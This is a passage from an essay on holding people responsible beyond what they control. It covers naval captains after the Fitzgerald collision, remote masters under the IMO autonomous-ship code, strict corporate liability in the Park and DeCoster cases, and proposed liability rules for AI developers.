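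The Navy's collision report attributes much of this to Benson's poor judgment and repeats that his responsibility was absolute. It also says that "no single person bears full responsibility for this incident". These statements can both be true, because Benson may have to answer for everything that happened on the ship while bearing only part of the blame for it.

### Why make one person answer for everything?

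One reason to hold the captain responsible is that people in a large organisation can otherwise each blame someone else. On the Fitzgerald, the officers on the bridge and the radar team below decks did not share what they knew, and both could blame broken equipment, the repair yard and headquarters. If the captain has to answer for all of it, somebody has a duty to find out what went wrong. The journalist Vermont Royster defended the Navy's standard in a 1952 editorial that naval officers still read. In a passage quoted in USNI Blog's *Hobson's Revenge* (2019), he admitted that it may seem cruel to ask "good and well-intentioned men to account for their deeds". But he was defending a demand for an account, and one can ask that of a person who did nothing wrong.

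Absolute responsibility should also give captains an incentive to prepare. A captain who can't blame the officer of the deck for a mistake has a strong reason to test that officer beforehand. But fear of blame can make captains hide problems. ProPublica reports that when computer faults kept the Fitzgerald in port and Benson asked for help, his immediate superior shouted, "You expect me to fix your problems now?" Richardson told Congress he would give a medal to a captain who said a ship wasn't ready. Serving and former captains scoffed at this, and one called such a refusal "impossible". If a ship's readiness is entirely the captain's responsibility, superiors can treat an honest warning as an admission of failure. The incentive therefore works best for problems a captain can fix without help.

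The crew's trust matters too. Sailors asleep below the waterline cannot check what is happening on the bridge, and they have more reason to trust a captain who cannot escape responsibility by blaming a lieutenant. Benson did not try to blame Coppock. His rebuttal called her earlier performance "stellar", although she had pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But captains also need to trust the people above them. Jean Marie Sullivan, who commanded the USS Whidbey Island, told ProPublica that she was willing to die for her job, but that this was hard if the organisation didn't have her back.

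Finally, captains accept these terms. Officers compete for command, which brings great authority, and Sullivan said that all captains accept responsibility for what happens aboard even while they are asleep. Benson wrote that he should be "rightly held to account for every action" on his ship, including the crew's efforts to save it while he lay injured. Their consent is a good reason to think the arrangement is fair, just as it can be fair for someone who hires a car to pay for damage that was not their fault. However, consent covers only the terms people knew about. The homicide charge shocked Benson's fellow officers because they had never understood command to carry that risk. They also accepted responsibility in exchange for authority, and Junge told ProPublica that the Navy now holds captains accountable for far more than they have authority over.

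### Scapegoats, superiors and lost officers

Critics say the Navy used the doctrine to make Benson a scapegoat. In August 2017 his superiors considered the matter closed. They reopened it because another captain's ship had collided, and they announced the homicide charge days before Richardson was due to testify to Congress. One admiral described a "deflection campaign". The Navy denied that the hearings had affected its decisions on discipline. But the second accident changed nothing about what Benson had done, so it was a poor reason to treat him more harshly.

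The Navy also gave him little opportunity to answer. He gave up his appeal so that he could get medical treatment, his trial never took place, and he could not appeal against the letter of censure. He said he wrote his rebuttal because he had never had a chance to argue that he had acted reasonably. If a person is answerable for something, others should hear their answer before deciding whether to blame them.

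A related complaint is that absolute responsibility for captains shields admirals. Spencer wrote to Benson that he was "singularly responsible for assessing and balancing risk", but the Navy's own review found that headquarters had failed to assess and manage risk. The doctrine doesn't require shielding admirals, because one person can answer for a whole ship while another answers for sending it to sea undermanned. If anything, the principle that commanders answer for everything under their command should apply to admirals as well. The Navy dismissed Aucoin and pushed some other senior officers into early retirement, but it prosecuted no admiral. The admirals' failures don't excuse the crew's, though, since Coppock's watch had enough sailors to telephone the captain and wake him.

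The doctrine may also drive out good officers. One officer told ProPublica that he would rather retire than command a ship again. A hospital technician told Benson, without recognising him, that her son in the Navy was unsure he wanted a command because of how the Navy had treated "that poor guy". These two stories don't show how many officers left, and they are more about the criminal charges than the older custom of removing a captain after a collision. The Navy could keep that custom and stop bringing such charges where it has no evidence of a personal crime.

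### Is losing command a punishment?

U.S. 7th Fleet's *Seventh Fleet Announces USS Fitzgerald Accountability Determinations* (2017) can be read as presenting Benson's dismissal either as a penalty or as a judgment about his ability to lead. It mentioned his "absolute accountability" for safe navigation, which suggests a penalty, but the reason it gave was "a loss of confidence in his ability to lead". Formally, the dismissal was not a punishment, and the U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers* (2019) lists it separately from the non-judicial punishment he received.

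The answer matters because punishment expresses blame and is unjust without fault, whereas withdrawing trust requires only good reason to think someone else should command the ship. By August 2017 the Navy had already relieved Benson once, temporarily, because of his injuries. He was not at fault for being injured, but he had no right to keep command of a warship he was unfit to lead.

A loss of confidence still needs evidence about the person, and in Benson's case there was some. His officers had repeatedly ignored his orders, he had misjudged how well they could handle traffic, and nobody had investigated the near-collision in May. An admiral could reasonably doubt him on these grounds without deciding whether he deserved blame. But if a navy removes every captain after every serious collision, whatever the investigators find, it is imposing a penalty without regard to fault rather than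 assessing anyone's ability, even if it calls this a loss of confidence.

Sometimes a captain has done nothing wrong but the crew can no longer serve under him, perhaps because he reminds them of the friends they lost. That could be reason enough to replace him, but not to disgrace him. The Navy should then say publicly that he was not at fault and find him other work that suits his rank.

Benson had reason to feel that his dismissal was a punishment. He watched the news of it on a television in the base gym before his disciplinary hearing, and the dismissal all but ended his chances of promotion. Another captain, whose ship had run aground that January, called to warn him that his "membership to the club" was over. The Navy should have good evidence before it imposes such serious consequences, even though they do not turn a withdrawal of trust into a punishment.

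Unlike removal from command, the reprimand and the letter of censure both expressed blame. Benson no longer had a command when he was censured in April 2019, so the censure could not have protected a crew from a captain the Navy no longer trusted. Whether he deserved it depends largely on whether it was unreasonable to leave that watch without a senior officer on the bridge.

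## The master of a ship who is not on board

Commander Benson's cabin was 30 seconds' walk from the bridge, but the master (the legal term for the captain) of a merchant ship may now command it from an office in another country. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for ships that steer themselves or are operated from shore. Such a ship may have nobody aboard, but it still has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times.

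IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships, but it is not binding. It sets out what "should" happen, and each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) decides how to use its provisions when approving a ship. A binding version is due to be adopted by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several governments' delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

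### What a master ashore should have

Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the code, every ship, however it operates, should have a responsible human master with the means to intervene when necessary. Several other paragraphs explain those means.

Under paragraph 8.7.4, the people in charge, aboard or ashore, should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, assume responsibility and exercise control. The paragraph doesn't specify how much time is ample, but a warning two seconds before a crash, like the one the driver of the partly automated car received, would plainly fall short.

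Under paragraph 16.5, people should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. If it were not independent, a fault that sent the ship the wrong way might also disable the override.

The master also needs authority. Under paragraph 11.2.3.5, the company's safety procedures should preserve the master's "overriding authority". Paragraph 16.4.1.1 gives the master some control earlier, because the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to it, until the master has approved it.

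Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but paragraph 14.2.1.14 allows only one at a time. Before taking command at a control centre, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre (paragraph 14.2.1.15). The HAVEit engineers also put understanding before taking control.

The last condition is record-keeping. Under paragraph 9.10, the ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what people and software did. These records help a master answer for a collision afterwards, though they don't help anyone steer.

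These rules could remove the puzzle of the sleeping captain, because a master ashore can hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift and go home with no responsibility for the ship until the next one. But the code does not require shifts, and IMO's report records that the committee that adopted it decided separate provisions on delegating a master's tasks were not yet needed. It is therefore unclear what happens if a master goes to bed and leaves an operator on watch without handing over command.

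Paragraph 14.2.2.2 comes closest to the consistency rule. Under it, a company should not assign remote operators any task, duty or responsibility that they can't discharge safely and effectively from the control centre. A master who operates a ship from the centre is presumably a remote operator too. But the paragraph limits only what a company may assign. The master's responsibility "at all times" comes from IMO's code itself and has no such limit.

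### One master and three ships

Suppose a master at a control centre commands three crewless cargo ships, the Alma, the Berit and the Clara. The code sets no maximum number of ships per master. Under paragraph 5.9.4, each ship should have its own minimum staffing document, and the flag states should approve a joint plan for the centre's watches.

At 2 a.m. she takes over from a colleague, after spending an hour studying each ship's route, traffic and defects. All three links work well. She can see what is happening and has time to change it, so her ability matches her responsibility.

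At 3:10 the satellite link to the Berit weakens. The camera pictures stop, and her commands take ten seconds to arrive. The most important data should still get through, because paragraph 17.2.7 calls for data to be sent in order of priority. She can therefore follow the ship's position and order it into a "fallback state", a safe condition defined in advance, such as stopping in open water. She can still make decisions that can wait a minute, but she can't respond to emergencies that require steering by hand, such as a boat suddenly turning.

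Two minutes later, the Alma reports a fault in its engine cooling, and the Clara detects fishing boats ahead and proposes a new course. The master has about six minutes to check it. Under paragraph 13.4.2, her screen should sort the alerts by ship and let her pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. If a qualified colleague can take over the Alma and the Clara, she can concentrate on the Berit. If everyone else is busy, she is like the lifeguard with two drowning swimmers. She has time to look after any one of the ships but not all three, even though every screen is working properly.

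Suppose nobody is free. She turns to the Clara, because lives are at risk there, and leaves the Berit running normally. At 3:16 the Berit's link fails completely, and the override on her desk no longer reaches the ship. The Berit's software puts the ship into its fallback state and slows it down. At 3:20 a small freighter, whose crew did not expect the Berit to slow, runs into it.

For those four minutes she was responsible for the Berit's safety but could not influence anything the ship did. If "ought" implies "can", she had no duty to steer it. She still had duties she could perform, such as trying a backup link and asking the coastguard to warn nearby ships by radio.

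Whether she is to blame depends mostly on the six minutes before the link failed. A single command at 3:12 would have put the Berit into its fallback state while she could still watch it and warn others. If the centre's procedures called for that command whenever a link became so weak, she made a mistake, though an easy one to make with three alerts on the screen. If weak links usually recovered, and stopping in traffic was itself dangerous, her choice may have been reasonable. The company that gave her three ships and the flag states that agreed to it would then face the harder questions. According to paragraph 6.4.2, adding even a second ship to a control centre may mean reviewing the assumptions behind its approval.

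The link comes back at 3:30. The master now needs several minutes to find out where the other ship is and how badly both ships are damaged. A new master would have that time before becoming responsible for the Berit, but this master has been responsible for it throughout.

### A responsibility gap or a capability gap?

In debates about autonomous machines, a "responsibility gap" is a harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the more precise risk with autonomous ships is a "capability gap", in which somebody has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to discharge it. This was the master's position at 3:16.

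A capability gap is the same thing as a breach of the consistency rule. It is useful to distinguish it from a responsibility gap because closing a responsibility gap can open a capability gap. For example, appointing a master ashore makes somebody responsible for the ship but does not by itself enable that person to control it.

Neves da Luz finds four things in the code that a master needs: information they can understand, time to use it, clear lines of authority, and a record that lets others work out later whether the master could realistically have intervened. The record matters for fairness because, without it, investigators might see only that the master had an override and did not use it.

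Rescue at sea is a hard test of whether a master ashore has the necessary abilities. International law requires masters to help people in distress, but a crewless ship has nobody aboard to pull them out of the water. The drafters kept this duty and tried to make it achievable by providing, in paragraphs 21.2.2 to 21.2.4, that the ship should have a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Rescue Federation still finds it unclear how such a ship would carry out a rescue or where it would put survivors. A master ashore could at least send the ship to the spot, search with its sensors and pass on messages, but that may not be enough to save someone in cold water.

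Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, works from a draft and sees a contradiction in requiring a human to oversee and control a function that is autonomous, meaning that it needs no human intervention. The two are compatible in principle, since a machine can work without help while somebody stands ready to stop it, but staying ready is difficult in practice. Paragraph 8.7.2 provides that the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. As with drivers and pilots, this becomes harder the better the software works. Taken literally, the paragraph may require more than people can do.

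### Who pays, and who could be prosecuted?

When Neves da Luz calls the master responsible under the code, he means responsible for operating the ship safely, which is a prospective responsibility. Other law determines civil and criminal liability, including who pays for a collision.

That law is mostly older than autonomous ships. The conventions on maritime liability assume that a master and crew are on board, and Hill Dickinson's lawyers expect that claimants may now pursue control centres and software developers as well as shipowners. Another law firm, Penningtons Manches Cooper, imagines in *Act now, not later* that an autonomous ship hits a fishing boat after its software makes a bad decision. The owner, the control centre, the developer and the flag state that certified the ship are all possible defendants. The firm adds that there would be no master to interview. Under the adopted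 code there would be one, but the interview would not show who has to pay.

The firm also points to a rule that gives carriers a defence when a navigational error by the master or crew damages cargo. It is unclear whether the defence applies when software makes the error. If it doesn't, cargo owners could recover their losses when the software made the error but not when the master did, which would give a carrier a reason to argue that its master was in control.

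How to divide responsibility in practice between ship, master and control centre is still an open question, according to Kasimatis in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*. Kasimatis wrote the article for DNV, a classification society, which inspects and certifies ships.

At the May session, one state raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, according to IMO's report. If owners were strictly liable, the freighter's crew could receive compensation without a court deciding whether the master should have acted at 3:12. She could still be prosecuted. As with naval command, someone who is responsible for a ship at all times need not be guilty of a crime whenever it is damaged, but the code contains no such assurance.

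### The master and the mine manager

Masters had to answer for other people's decisions long before ships had autonomous software. *Who's In Charge?*, published by CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, contains an anonymous account of a ship mining diamonds off the coast of Africa. Local law made no distinction between mines on land and at sea, so the mine manager was responsible for the whole operation, but international law made the master responsible for all of it too. The writer recalls that relations between the two "could be somewhat strained." A court could apparently have jailed the master over something the mine manager had decided alone.

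Everyone involved, including the government, accepted a compromise. The master was in full charge whenever the ship was moving or anchoring. While the ship held its position to mine, the manager ran the mining, but the master stayed responsible for the safety of the ship and everyone aboard. In effect, the master could veto anything unsafe the manager wanted to do.

The veto gave the master authority to match an existing responsibility. It also made blame fairer, because a master who knows an operation is dangerous and can forbid it is answerable for the decision to let it go ahead. Still, this depended on the master knowing enough about mining to recognise the danger, and on the manager announcing plans before carrying them out.

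An override lets a master veto what the software does. The mining ship's master was aboard, and could walk over and ask the manager what was happening. A master ashore depends on a link and a screen, and the software may act before she understands what it is doing. She therefore needs the other conditions in IMO's code too, because without them she will have a veto but no practical chance to use it.

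### Testing the conditions

Governments and companies will test whether control centres can meet these conditions in practice during an "experience-building phase", in which they try out the code before a binding version replaces it. The committee agreed in May to hold this trial, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. The next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so by the first week of December the committee had not decided on a framework for the trial. The working group's draft instructions for that session are to design the framework, a reporting form and a data store.

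Neves da Luz wants the trial to include weak links, competing alerts from several ships, handovers between control centres, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He thinks we may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from uneventful voyages. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, warns that evidence from promotional trials in controlled conditions could create false confidence, and suggests recording whether control was individual, shared, transferred or unclear. Companies will be reluctant to report their own failures, so the design of the reporting form may matter a good deal.

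When responsibility exceeds ability, one can reduce the responsibility or increase the ability. Britain's Parliament mostly reduced the responsibility of the person sitting in a self-driving car. The IMO's drafters kept the master's old role whole and increased the master's ability instead. Their code lists what a master must have for the role to be workable, and the list contains the parts of the consistency rule. A flag state can refuse to approve a ship that lacks these things, and a master can cite the list when refusing a fourth ship. But if something on the list fails during a voyage, the master remains responsible.

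## A company president and the rats in the warehouse: strict liability

Since 1943 the US Supreme Court has held that people who run American food companies can be guilty of a crime without having known that anything was wrong. They have no guarantee that only the blameworthy will be prosecuted, just as a master ashore has none under IMO's code.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In late 1971, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent 12 days in Acme's Baltimore warehouse. They found mouse droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors, and a bale of lime Jello with a hole chewed in it. The FDA wrote to Park in January 1972, and a vice-president told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with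 the problem. When the inspectors came back in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at some of the food.

The government charged both Acme and Park with five misdemeanours. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, and a jury convicted him on every count. The judge fined him $50 for each, or $250 in all.

### "Mr. Park is the man responsible"

At his trial, Park agreed that he was responsible for sanitation, along with everything else in the company. He had assigned it to "dependable subordinates", and he did not think he could have done anything more constructive than they were already doing. Under cross-examination, he accepted that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company."

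Most chief executives would say the same. They would be describing their role, and perhaps promising to answer for what happens. But the prosecutor meant that Park was guilty of a crime when he told the jury that Park's system for keeping food clean had failed three times and that "Mr. Park is the man responsible".

The most damaging evidence was an April 1970 letter in which the FDA told Park about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. Apart from the division's vice-president, the same people looked after sanitation there and in Baltimore. So a year and a half before the inspectors went to Baltimore, Park had reason to doubt that his subordinates were dependable.

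An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict Park without any "wrongful action" on his part. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three.

### From Dotterweich to Park

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on its 1943 decision in *United States v. Dotterweich*. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich of shipping two misbranded drugs and one adulterated one.

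The Court upheld his conviction by a single vote. It reasoned that people who buy food and drugs cannot check whether the products are pure. A company can act only through individuals, and if courts punish only companies, companies may come to treat the fines as a licence fee. Congress could therefore put "the burden of acting at hazard" on an otherwise innocent person who stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". The Court refused to define that relation and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to recognise it.

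In Park's case, Chief Justice Warren Burger explained it more fully. Officers of a food company have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the officer failed to do so, but not that the officer knew about it or took part. Burger admitted that this was demanding, "and perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose such positions. The Navy's defenders make a similar argument about captains.

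### What the Court did not require

But Burger wrote that the Act "does not require that which is objectively impossible." Officers may argue that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. They must offer some evidence for this, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power.

The Court thus did not require proof of a guilty mind but kept a requirement of control. It described the officers it had in mind as having power "commensurate with that responsibility", almost the phrase the Navy's regulations use about a captain's authority. This control is exercised earlier, through other people. Burger remarked in a footnote that even if no president can control daily conditions in 874 shops, he may still be able to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses. Park could have sent his own inspectors to Baltimore after the first letter, or replaced the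 people who had failed in Philadelphia.

But very little is objectively impossible for the president of a large company. He could visit every warehouse each month, or close the worst of them. A president who did everything reasonable might still have had the power to do more, and so could not claim to have been powerless. Whether that president is guilty depends on how one reads Burger's opinion. Burger wrote that the offence implies "some measure of blameworthiness", which suggests that carelessness is necessary for guilt. He also wrote that the Act requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which a merely reasonable president might not meet.

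Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the negligence standard he thought the majority had described, but he dissented because nobody had explained it to the jury. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", and had warned them that being president was not enough for guilt, but he never told them what would be enough. Stewart wrote that this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. He accepted that a properly instructed jury might also have convicted Park. But he worried that someone could go to prison in a later case under the same vague instruction, since even a first offence carried a sentence of up to a year.

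### Three months in prison

In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld prison sentences under the same doctrine. Austin DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

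The government accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, but both had plenty of reason to suspect it. Tests of their hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella increasingly often since 2006, yet the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The DeCosters had got rid of salmonella at their farms in Maine by following experts' advice, but did not fully carry out the same measures in Iowa. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector.

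The DeCosters argued that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for other people's acts. Lawyers call this kind of responsibility vicarious liability, where a supervisor is liable for what a subordinate did merely because of their relationship. Judge Diana Murphy replied that the DeCosters were liable for their own negligent failure to prevent the outbreak. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed that they had been negligent, and wrote separately to say that Park's case requires negligence to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation. According to FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* (2016), all three judges appeared to think that prison for purely vicarious liability would be unconstitutional.

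The third judge, Arlen Beam, would have overturned the sentences. He pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and that no federal rule required the company to test its eggs until July 2010. He added that salmonella is a constant danger in egg production, and that the company recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once it learned of the outbreak. He thought that nobody should go to prison without a guilty mind, and that the DeCosters had none because they did not know about the contamination.

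Beam's description of the DeCosters' conduct as "almost wholly nonculpable" is hard to accept, given the test results and the manure. A better objection is to how the court established their fault. They did not admit negligence when they pleaded guilty. The trial judge found the relevant facts at sentencing, where he needed only to think them more likely than not. The DeCosters had agreed to this procedure, so they could not fairly complain of it on appeal. But if prison is acceptable only because the defendant was negligent, a defendant who has not agreed to this procedure should be able to insist that a jury find negligence beyond reasonable doubt. The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule Park's case, and in 2017 it declined to hear them.

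### A fair opportunity, or a fair bet?

Hart, who invented the drunken sea captain, gave the best-known argument against punishing people without fault. In *Punishment and Responsibility* he argued that the law should punish only people who had the normal capacity to obey it and a fair opportunity to use that capacity. He based this on the value of being able to plan one's life, not on the idea that wicked people deserve to suffer. He thought that when the law accepts excuses, people can make such plans because anyone who chooses to obey can be fairly sure of staying out of prison. Strict criminal liability takes away that assurance, because a person can try hard to obey and still be convicted.

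Burger's impossibility defence gives an officer an opportunity to avoid punishment, but that opportunity may not be fair. Park's was fair enough, since he learned from the Philadelphia letter what was wrong and had time to act. A president who had received no such letter, and had sensible reasons to trust the warehouse managers, would have a serious complaint under Hart's principle. The complaint would hold even if the fine were only $50, because a criminal conviction also condemns the person.

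The legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended "outcome responsibility", a form of responsibility that doesn't require fault. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) he observed that people take credit for good results that are partly due to chance. An investor whose shares happen to rise keeps the profit, and a footballer whose shot goes in off a defender gets the goal. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet on how things will turn out, and held that people who take the gains from good luck must also bear the losses from bad luck. He thought such a system was fair if it applies impartially, gives each person a share of the good results as well as the bad, and leaves most people better off over time. He excluded people who lack the capacity to make ordinary decisions, because they would nearly always lose.

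Honoré also argued, more fundamentally, that if results counted as people's own only when they had fully controlled them, people would have no record of achievements and failures, and so hardly any identity as agents. Outcome responsibility is chiefly about who gets the credit and who bears the loss, whereas strict moral answerability concerns what the lorry driver must explain to the parents.

A company has much less reason to object to these bets than a person does. A person can object that nobody agreed to them, and that it is no comfort to someone ruined by a single accident that most people come out ahead. But Acme chose to open 874 shops, kept the profits from all of them, and made so many bets that its good and bad luck would roughly even out. It could hardly complain of unfairness if it had to compensate a customer its food made ill, even if it had been careful.

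Honoré's argument supports making Acme pay, but not convicting Park. Honoré thought that outcome responsibility alone was not enough even for a legal duty to compensate, and that the law should also look for something such as fault or a specially dangerous activity. Hart was writing mainly about punishment. So one can accept both arguments and hold that a careful company should sometimes pay for the harm it does, but that nobody should become a criminal without a fair opportunity to avoid it.

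### Making a careful company pay

Strict liability can be defended for its effects as well as its fairness. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that it can prevent harm that a negligence rule would allow.

Suppose a company blasts rock near a village, and each week of blasting is worth $6,000 to it. Without precautions, the expected harm to the villagers (the average, given how likely each accident is) is $10,000 a week. Precautions cost $3,000 a week and cut the expected harm to $5,000. A court would call it negligent to leave them out, because they cost less than the $5,000 of harm they prevent.

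| | Stop blasting | Blast without precautions | Blast with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected harm to villagers | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Net result for everyone together | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Company's net result under negligence | 0 | −4 | +3 |
| Company's net result under strict liability | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays only for its precautions. It spends 3 on them and gains 6 from blasting, so it continues, while the villagers bear losses of 5. The full cost of the blasting is 8, which is more than the 6 it brings in. Under strict liability the company has to pay all 8, so it stops.

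Both rules give the company a reason to take precautions, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to blast less often or stop. A court could call the blasting itself negligent, but it would have to work out what each week's work was worth to the company and how much was too much. Shavell assumed that courts mostly look at how carefully people do something and seldom at how much they do it. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the company, which knows its own business. If the blasting were worth 9, the company would continue, pay the villagers, and still have 1 left.

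The rule therefore still depends on control. The company can decide whether to blast, even though it cannot prevent the accidents that happen despite its precautions. This kind of control seemed much too weak to justify blame, because John could have avoided breaking Jane's vase only by staying out of her shop. But it can justify liability, because making a company pay does not imply that it was wrong to blast. The payment is a cost of blasting, which may still be the right decision.

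The argument has limits, some of which Shavell pointed out. If the villagers can also reduce the harm, for example by not building houses beside the quarry, full compensation weakens their reason to do so. No liability rule of this sort leads everyone to take the right amount of care and also engage in the right amount of activity. Strict liability may also stop a worthwhile activity if much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the company for it.

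The argument also does not extend from Acme to its president, Park. He did not receive the whole value of the Baltimore warehouse, so a personal penalty equal to the whole harm would give him a reason to close warehouses that were worth keeping open.

### Products that do things nobody intended

The European Union's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so surprising behaviour alone does not make an AI system defective.

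The directive partly ties liability to control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared only after the product was sold, but not if the defect comes from software updates still under its control or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive also includes a defence that resembles Burger's. A manufacturer is generally not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may keep or introduce exceptions. This defence could matter a good deal for AI, since even the best experts cannot yet reliably predict what a new model will do.

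The law covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the relevant date forward by one day. The directive may therefore not cover a model that damages someone's computers while its developer is still testing it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible for this kind of harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. European lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

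Three members of the US Congress are drafting a SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A third party might be a business whose network a model breaks into during a test. The business never bought the model or agreed to any terms, and like the people who ate Acme's food, it could do little to protect itself. Liability for unintended actions need not be strict, because harm caused by negligence is unintended too. But a developer could no longer defend itself by saying that it never told the model to do it. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another draft, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

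The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would go further. It would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage to property. Developers could not escape liability by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Under the bill, liability is justified partly because reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. This reverses the consistency rule, under which a lack of control would count against holding anyone responsible. Courts have long reasoned in the same way as the bill about blasting. If care cannot make an activity safe, the most important decision left is whether to do it, and the developer makes that decision.

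Shavell's figures show what a negligence rule would miss. A developer that tested a model as thoroughly as its competitors do would probably count as careful, and the public would bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether releasing the model was worth that risk or whether to test it for another six months. LawAI, a research group, considers the likely damage to innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, and answers that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This answer is good where developers can charge for most of the benefit they create, but weaker for a model that helps scientists find a cure, because most of the people the cure saves will never pay the developer.

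### What insurance changes

Suppose a thousand equally careful companies each have a one in a thousand chance of causing five million dollars of harm this year. On average, one of them will. Without insurance, that company loses five million and the others lose nothing, although they all had the same control over the risk. If they all insure, each pays about $5,000 plus the insurer's costs, so the amount depends on the risk it chose to create and hardly at all on luck. The victim still receives the full five million.

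This is the main reason liability beyond control is easier to justify for an insured company than for an individual. Insurance brings each company's payments back into line with what it controlled. It also answers the objection to Honoré's bets, since no one loses everything on a single bet. A company can add the premium to its prices, so that the customers who benefit from a risky product help pay for its risks. If insurers charge careless companies more, companies still have a reason to be careful.

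Individuals can insure too, and most drivers have to. If an insurer pays the parents of the child whom the lorry driver killed, the driver's liability need not ruin him. But he could not insure against a conviction, because no one else could serve three months in prison for him, and the disgrace would be his alone. So the contrast between companies and individuals partly reflects the difference between paying and being punished.

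Very large harms are harder to insure against. Insurance works best when accidents are independent, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single flaw could harm all their customers in the same week. The damage might then exceed what any insurer or developer could pay.

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to be careful. Suppose the expected harms of 10 and 5 in Shavell's example come from a disaster that would cost 500 and has a 2% chance of happening without precautions and a 1% chance with them. If the company is uninsured and owns only 100, it can lose at most 100, so it expects to pay 2 in damages without precautions. With precautions, it expects to pay 1 in damages plus 3 for the precautions, a total of 4. It therefore does better by blasting carelessly, even under strict liability. The state could require the company to insure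 for the full 500, or a regulator could inspect its precautions directly.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill does not require developers to carry insurance. According to its findings, no victim or downstream business could absorb or insure against a catastrophe, but a developer might not be able to either. The bill exempts users, businesses that merely deploy a model, passive investors, and individual board members who do not manage the work. But its definition of a developer includes "any person" who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority, and a court might read that to include a chief executive. The executive could then owe more than anyone could pay, for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Park, by contrast, faced only $250 in fines and was allowed to argue that he had been powerless.

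## A military commander and troops out of reach

John Park was fined $250, and he could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to keep rodents out of his warehouse. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, argued in 1945 that he had been powerless to restrain his soldiers, but an American military commission sentenced him to death.

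### The case against Yamashita

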